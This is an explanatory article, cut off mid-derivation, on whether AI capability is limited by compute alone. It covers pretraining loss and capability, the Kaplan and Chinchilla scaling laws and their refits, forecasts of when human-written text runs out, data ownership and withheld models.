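# Is AI progress limited by compute alone? Data supply, data ownership and control over deployment

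## What could limit AI capability besides computing power?

Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that predict text. Developers train a model by starting with a mathematical function full of arbitrary numbers, running a great deal of text through it, and adjusting the numbers so that its predictions improve. Between 2022 and 2025, developers multiplied the computing power behind the best models by a factor of thousands, and the models became far more capable. The gain can't be credited to computing power alone, because the same developers also gathered more text, paid experts to write better examples, and found more efficient methods. More computing power may not keep producing gains if text runs short, if its owners withhold it, or if companies and governments keep finished models out of use.

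### How developers train a model

A very small model has all the parts of a large one. In October 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a teaching project that lets anyone train a simple chatbot. Its model has about 561 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training and used to measure a model's size. The programmer Willison (2025) reported that four hours of training on a rented machine with eight Nvidia processors is enough to produce a model that can hold a nearly coherent conversation. At about $24 an hour, this costs roughly $100.

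Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a token averages about 0.8 of an English word. At twenty training tokens per parameter, a customary ratio, a model of nanochat's size processes about 11 billion of them. Each token requires roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter. Training compute, the total number of operations, is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

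6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^19 operations

Researchers count these operations in FLOP. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used less than 10^26 FLOP each to train most of the models it released in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That many FLOP would be enough to train nanochat about 2.6 million times.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers track pretraining by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation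 with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 yields 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 yields 2.30. The overall loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Karpathy's nanochat recipe next uses some 568,000 sample conversations, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems, then a smaller set of about 21,000 examples. An optional reinforcement learning (RL) stage follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For nanochat, the tasks are arithmetic word problems with answers that a program can check. In one published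 run, the model solved 4.6% of the problems before RL and 7.6% after it. Large laboratories do the same with far harder tasks, and they call each combination of task, working setting and scoring method an RL environment.

### Why loss and capability are different measures

Much of the evidence about compute concerns loss, but most people who ask about AI progress want to know what models can do. Loss and capability often move together. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks perceived performance. But Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on RL at all.

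The size of that omission became clear when Pachocki and Kaplan published their companies' loss figures in November and December 2026. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Radar Digital gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be used to rank a Claude against a GPT, and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 22-point rise at nearly constant loss.

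The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated to match. Caution is warranted partly because OpenAI measured its loss on held-out material from its own codebase, and better prediction of one company's code need not carry over to medicine or law.

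Even without RL, test scores improve unevenly as loss falls. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) addresses this problem for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3 while one wrong answer stays at 0.4. Its loss on the right answer falls, but it still scores zero because the wrong answer is more likely. Once the right answer's probability passes 0.4, the model gets full credit. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the ability being tested seems to appear suddenly.

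### The claim that compute decides

The belief that more compute reliably makes AI more capable has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, compute alone determines capability, and with enough of it, shortages of anything else are temporary or unimportant. In the weak form, compute matters most when the other inputs increase along with it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is usually cited in support of the strong form of this claim. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of research and argued that general methods that exploit growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human understanding of a subject. In chess, massive search beat programs built on grandmasters' concepts, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that exploiting computation is "the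 only thing that matters in the long run".

Sutton's bold claim compares computation with hand-built expertise and hardly treats data as a rival. He credits the later success of speech recognition to both, citing more computation "together with learning on huge training sets". The example of Go better supports the strong form of the claim. Programs learned Go by playing against themselves, using computation to generate the experience they learned from. If the same method works for most of what people want from AI, a shortage of data is really a shortage of compute. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, which tasks such as writing a legal brief lack.

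*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical evidence for the importance of compute. It relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. The paper attributes 80–90% of the performance differences among the best models to compute.

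This result is strong evidence that scale matters but weak evidence that compute alone does. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is model size and D is the amount of training text, so doubling the text at constant model size also doubles the compute figure. They count high-quality datasets as part of a developer's "secret sauce". The regression cannot distinguish the strong form of the claim, that compute alone drove the gains, from the weak form, that compute and data grew together and each needed the other. Distinguishing them requires cases in which compute grows and data does not. In those cases, the strong form implies that the gains continue at nearly the old rate, while the weak form implies that they shrink.

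Better algorithms complicate both forms because they let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest compute behind Claude's 2026 models, and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

### Data supply, ownership and control over use

Besides compute, the most direct limit on AI capability is the supply of data. People have written a finite amount of text, and today's training methods use it inefficiently. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that a language model trains on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. It distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: quantity, quality and coverage.

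Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia-style encyclopaedia articles. Quality is how well the data demonstrates a skill. Experts can improve a set of mathematics problems that has only final answers by writing step-by-step solutions, without adding any problems. Coverage is which skills and facts the data includes at all. Forethought gives the example of a developer who has many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. Another million finished spreadsheets would add quantity but not fill that gap. OpenAI reportedly tried to fill it by paying more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training material.

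Ownership can limit training even where suitable data is plentiful. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers hold detailed records of skilled work, but a developer may be unable to obtain them, or may lack the provenance (the record of origin, owner and terms) needed to show that it may use them. Forethought explains that a firm might refuse to share its records because a model trained on them would also serve its competitors. AI companies currently try to attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects most such firms in competitive industries to agree eventually, either because AI companies can offer a very high price or because an exclusive arrangement can keep the resulting model inside the firm that supplied the data. It also lists several things that could prevent such deals, including distrust of the AI company, resistance from employees and legal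 barriers around customer data.

Deployment control means the decisions and rules that determine whether a trained model is put into use, for whom and for what purposes. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the charts that Kaplan published include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic had made public. Some proposed controls would act earlier, by restraining training itself. Pachocki suggests that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

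### How the binding constraint shifts

AI capability can have several limits that don't all matter at the same time. The binding constraint at a given moment is the input whose increase would raise capability most, because the others are in better supply.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model of a certain size. Its processors can handle 10 trillion tokens in the time available, and it has the right to use 15 trillion. Compute is the limit, because the laboratory could not process any more text. If it triples its processors, it can handle 30 trillion tokens but still has only 15 trillion to use. Publishers own another 20 trillion but refuse to license them, so the limit is now ownership rather than compute or the amount of text that exists. If the publishers agree to license their text, the laboratory has 35 trillion tokens and compute is again the limit, at 30 trillion.

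In practice, inputs are less rigid than this. A lab short of text can repeat what it has, train a larger model on it, or use a model to generate more, and each substitute works up to a point. The weak form of the compute claim depends heavily on how far these substitutes can go.

Something like the imaginary sequence seems to have happened in 2025. Forethought holds that progress that year was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. OpenAI's figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.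 If so, additional good RL environments had become more valuable than a large amount of additional web text.

However, flat loss alone does not prove that text was the obstacle, because OpenAI may have chosen to spend its compute elsewhere. The rapid fall in loss since early 2026 is just as hard to explain, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders would need that chart to begin to judge how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better data or methods.

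### What a limit can affect

People who argue over whether data or regulation "limits AI" are often talking about different outcomes. A limit may lower the capability of the best existing model, make a capability slower or more expensive to reach without preventing it, or restrict what people outside the lab can use.

Missing data can limit what even the best models can do. If no recordings show how technicians diagnose a certain machine, no environment lets a model practise, and the skill does not carry over from other training, every laboratory's model will do the job badly, whatever the laboratory's budget. Licence fees, and the need to hire bankers to recreate work that banks will not share, usually raise costs and cause delays, but the developer eventually gets the data. Efficiency gains lower the cost of a given ability. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the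 compute needed to reach a fixed and rather low score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 over the period they studied. Models had already reached that score by January 2023, so the later, smaller models that matched it needed less compute for an existing ability but did not extend what AI could do.

A laboratory can build a capable model and withhold it from the public, as Anthropic has done with its November model. Anyone who judges progress by released products will then underestimate the best model, and may mistake a delayed release for a slowdown in research. Withholding a model can also slow research if the laboratory keeps it from its own researchers, who would otherwise use it to help build the next one.

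## What do the scaling laws say about model size, data and compute?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. Researchers train many small models, measure each one's loss and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to estimate a much larger model's loss before training it. The formulas also help test whether compute alone decides capability, because one can hold the data fixed, increase compute and calculate how the loss changes.

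### From bigger models to more data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling law for large language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Across this range the loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of a given input multiplied the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as neither data nor compute limited the model.

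Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how developers should divide additional compute between larger models and more data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of data only in proportion to C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Data still mattered, because returns diminished whenever model size or data stayed fixed while the other grew. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times more data to avoid a performance penalty.

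Developers followed the advice about size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that such models were far too big for their data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and found the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. They estimated that the best model size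 grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

They tested the advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla clearly did better, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, and beating it on all but four of 62 tasks in another collection, BIG-bench. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text. It was also the only such test at large scale.

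### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study's learning rate schedule had skewed its results. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. The 2020 study used the same schedule for runs of every length, so short runs ended with the learning rate still high and performed worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

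Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result, with exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered the exponent to about 0.70. Shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60, because the old warmup had taken up most or all of the ideal training run for a small model. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as the DeepMind team had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size, without any learning-rate decay, brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52.

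Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two studies' results to how the 2020 study counted parameters. It excluded embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song removed embeddings from the DeepMind formula and restricted it to the model sizes of the 2020 study, they obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

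The two explanations overlap, and in both the error comes from small models and would have shrunk in larger ones. Further checks have supported the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the ratio were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that it stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

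### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Some of it is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "my favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in language. It shrinks toward zero as N grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. As D grows, it also shrinks toward zero, at a rate set by β.

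Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants but got sharply different ones. They recovered data on 245 runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same formula. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later explained that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them.

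| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The refit deserves more weight because it follows the data more closely, but it is still imprecise. The standard error of B is about 1,293, more than half the estimate of B.

### How to split a compute budget

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget C who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives the loss as a function of N alone:

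L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the second term and raises the third, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The lowest loss is where these two effects cancel, so that the slope with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^(α+1) = βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1)

Multiplying both sides by N and writing 1/D for 6N/C gives a simpler condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives:

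N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and a hundred times more compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times more data. With the 2020 exponents, the same increase in compute would have called for only about 3.5 times more data.

For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the refit gives a best model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. The original constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter, and the ratio rises with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 70 and point out that it contradicts the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used.

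The refit's estimates are very uncertain at larger scales. At 10^26 FLOP, it is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 26 trillion tokens in total. A developer planning a run of that size could therefore misjudge how much text it needs by a factor of three.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users often overtrain a smaller model instead. According to the refit, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, which is 2.6 times the data, and 30% more training compute. Overtraining saves compute each time someone uses the model, but it makes data run short sooner.

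### When compute grows and data does not

Suppose a developer has collected all the text it can get, so that D is fixed, and keeps buying processors. It can train an ever larger model, and A/N^α shrinks toward zero. B/D^β does not change. However much compute the developer adds, the loss cannot fall below:

E + B/D^β

The table gives this floor for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and for 15 trillion, the stock of the imaginary laboratory in the previous section.

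| Training tokens (D) | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.6934 + 0.1423 = 1.8357 | 1.8172 + 0.0752 = 1.8924 |
| 15 trillion | 1.6934 + 0.0724 = 1.7658 | 1.8172 + 0.0316 = 1.8488 |

The gap between the two fits' floors is larger than the change a tenfold increase in data would make. The refit's floor at 15 trillion tokens is higher than the original fit's floor at 1.4 trillion. Much of the gap comes from E, which more data can't reduce. But the fits also differ on how much a developer can gain from more text. In the original fit, the shortage of data adds about twice as much loss as it does in the refit.

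The floor matters long before a model reaches it, though its effect grows slowly. The next table multiplies Chinchilla's compute. In the "data fixed" columns, all the new compute goes into a larger model, and in the "both grow" columns, model and data grow by the same factor.

| Training compute | Original, data fixed | Original, both grow | Refit, data fixed | Refit, both grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
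| Chinchilla's | 1.921 | 1.921 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 1.875 | 1.854 | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 1.854 | 1.806 | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 1.844 | 1.773 | 1.900 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.836 | 1.693 | 1.892 | 1.817 |

On the refit, with data fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute brings 85% of the improvement it would bring with growing data, but the third brings only 39%. On the original fit, the figures are 69% and 29%, and a hundred times more compute with fixed data achieves no more than ten times more compute with growing data. A developer that runs out of new text could therefore see little slowdown for one generation of models, then a large slowdown over the next two.

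Differences of a few hundredths in loss can matter. Gopher's loss is only 0.026 above Chinchilla's under the refit, and 0.046 above it under the original fit. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, although some of that gap may come from its other improvements.

The formula also gives the compute needed to make up for having less data. To match Chinchilla's loss with half its data, a developer would need 1.2 times the compute under the refit and 1.9 times under the original fit. With a quarter of the data, they would need 3.7 times and 33 times the compute, respectively. With an eighth, no model of any size could match that loss under either fit.

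These estimates are probably too low when data is very scarce. With a quarter of the data, the refit gives a trillion-parameter model trained on about a third of a token per parameter. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had similarly little data for their size, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found more broadly in *Skaling* that the standard formula is accurate when model size and data are in proportion but inaccurate when they are far out of balance, because it simply adds the penalties for limited model size and limited data. In their measurements, increasing both inputs together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, k, so that the benefit of increasing one input depends on the other.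 Under the revised formula, loss with fixed data still cannot fall below E + (B/D^β)^k, however large the model.

Real models can also do worse than the floor. A model with too many parameters for its data may overfit, meaning it memorises its training examples and predicts new ones less well. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the standard formula cannot represent this, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows. In their experiments on recognising handwritten digits, the best model for 60,000 training images had around 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse. Developers can limit the harm from overfitting in language models by stopping training in time. Kaplan and colleagues did so, and in their runs the loss levelled off as they trained larger models on a small dataset.

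### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts tokens regardless of their quality, so a billion tokens of spam add as much to D as a billion tokens of clear explanation. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes an extra term for quality, since developers who filter out noisy text reach a lower loss with the same compute. In the standard formula, this benefit can only appear as a change in the fitted constants. The floor of 1.892 is therefore specific to DeepMind's text and methods, and a developer with better text or training methods could have a lower one.

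Gaps in coverage also don't show up in the loss, which can be excellent even if the training data contains no examples of some skill, as long as the test set lacks them too. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula treats every token as new, so repeated text needs its own law.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the score R that a model reaches after an amount C of RL compute with an S-shaped formula, which in slightly changed notation is:

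R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the score before RL, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling depends on the training method, and a method that learns slowly can reach a higher score than one that starts fast. This result only partly supports the strong compute claim. RL lets a developer turn compute into capability without adding pretraining text, but the gains from any given method eventually level off.

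So far, forecasts of RL performance also hold only over a short range of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed runs closely. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less steady in coding and planning.

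The formula also predicts only loss, and how loss translates into useful ability is uncertain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted test accuracy directly from compute, with an average error below three percentage points for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those used for the fit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that models with the same loss had about the same downstream ability, whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text.

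These findings are compatible if ability is predictable within one carefully controlled family of models but much less predictable across different data, tests and methods. In that case, a laboratory can forecast its next model's scores reasonably well, but an outsider can learn little from the curve about what a loss of 1.85 would mean for, say, legal work.

### Why a close fit does not settle the forecast

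Scaling laws have a good record when extrapolated moderately beyond the data they were fitted to. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the DeepMind runs with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of the larger ones. A standard power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a curve with more bend missed by 0.79%. But at a loss of about 2, an error of 1.34% is roughly 0.027, as large as the gap that the refit puts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The bent curve's smaller error also raises some doubt about whether a power law is the right shape. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight bend in their own data and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

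A scaling law can fit small training runs almost perfectly and still be wrong for large models. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, a power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. Its exponent was still wrong, because the flaws in the small runs were regular enough to form a smooth trend.

Even when the training runs are flawless, several curves may fit them equally well but diverge when extended beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the usual procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Much of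 this spread comes from imperfect fitting, and a more thorough search narrows it. But in an artificial dataset, two curves whose errors were within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. Videau and colleagues calculate that the standard formula and theirs give increasingly different values for the best ratio of tokens to parameters as training runs grow, with a hundredfold difference at the scale of the largest runs. Their ratio matches the measurements better, but those measurements come from much smaller models.

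However well it is fitted, a scaling law describes only what happens while the conditions of the original runs continue. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that a change in the data or the optimization can change the curve itself. The DeepMind curve came from runs in which fresh text was always available. A developer can use it to predict the loss from training on 200 trillion tokens, but not to find out whether anyone could obtain that many useful tokens.

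### What the laws imply for the strong compute claim

The loss formula has no separate term for compute. Compute affects loss only by letting a developer train a larger model (N) or process more tokens (D). This is hard to see in charts that plot loss against compute alone, because data usually grew along with compute, as it did in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues.

For pretraining on a fixed stock of text, the formula therefore contradicts the strong form of the claim, that compute alone determines capability. Extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, and their total has a limit. The formula also contradicts the idea that data alone determines capability, because if model size stays fixed while data grows without limit, the loss falls no lower than E + A/N^α. The weak form, that compute matters most when other inputs grow with it, is consistent with both results. The interaction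 between model size and data that Videau and colleagues measured gives it somewhat more support.

A defender of the strong form can accept all this and still deny that data is an independent limit, because the tokens in D need not be written by people and the formula does not cover reinforcement learning. Whether the strong form holds then depends on how well compute can replace new text and how much compute this takes.

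## How much human-written text is there, and when does it run out?

Whether compute can replace new text matters only if new text becomes scarce. Text "runs out" when a single training run uses all the usable text, so the next run can't use more, though later models can still learn from the same pages. The best-known forecast of when this will happen is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

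### Counting the text on the web

They began with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find, and multiplied three quantities:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

To estimate the number of pages in Google's index, Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If 1% of pages contain a word and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's counts are unreliable, since the ones it supplies to software developers, which the researchers used, are about twice those on its ordinary results page.

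The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive behind most open training datasets, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A byte is roughly one English letter, and a token takes up about four of them. The central values give:

250 billion × 7,000 × 1/4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion tokens because Villalobos and colleagues simulated the full range of each quantity instead of multiplying the central values. Multiplying the central values for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion unique addresses, gives about 130 trillion tokens, which matches their figure for that archive.

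The whole web also includes pages behind logins, which search engines can't count, so researchers estimated its size from the number of internet users. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount to the number of users in each of the other years, and added up the years.

| Stock of text | Median (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
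| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

### From raw text to usable text

Much of this text does not help a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from keeping about a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. They concluded that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without much loss of performance.

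Repetition works in the other direction. A developer can train on the same text for several epochs, or full passes, though later passes teach the model less. Villalobos and colleagues let repetition multiply the stock by up to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition is worth a factor of three, the two adjustments nearly cancel:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

Epoch AI gives the same figure for the effective stock, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. That figure includes repeats, and the stock has only about 100 trillion unique tokens (510 trillion × 0.2), which is the number to compare with the size of a developer's text collection.

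The forecast has already changed once. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. It assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which limited the stock to around 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the original estimate of all high-quality text. The 2022 forecast was too early because researchers had underestimated how much good text they could recover by filtering, and better filters could push back the current date too.

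### How fast supply and demand grow

Text accumulates far more slowly than developers add computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year and pretraining compute by a factor of 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year.

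| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1.03× | 1.2× |
| Size of training datasets, 2010–2024 | 2.4× | 80× |
| Training compute of frontier models, since 2020 | 5× | 3,100× |

The figure for web text is the least certain. Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, perhaps because links stop working about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google limits the index to save money. Villalobos and colleagues therefore allow for growth of 0% to 10% a year. At 3%, the indexed web gains about 15 trillion raw tokens a year, of which perhaps 3 trillion would remain after filtering.

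Villalobos and colleagues projected demand from the largest datasets of 2024, typically about 10 trillion tokens, by averaging two forecasts. One continues the historical growth of 2.4 times a year. The other is based on projected compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so data grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year when compute grows fivefold. In the combined forecast, dataset size reaches the effective stock in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for that date.

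The interval spans only a few years, even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, because demand grows so fast. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock makes it last less than ten months longer, and multiplying it by ten adds about two and a half years. Once all the text is in use, developers could keep improving their models for another three to six years, at a slowing rate, by training larger ones on the same text, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

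### How overtraining brings the limit forward

The 2028 date assumes that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, and many use far more. A run of 10^26 FLOP shows how much this matters. It is about a fifth the size of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI lists as that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Let r be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r. Training compute is then:

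C = 6 × N × D = 6D²/r

Solving for the number of tokens gives:

D = √(r × C/6)

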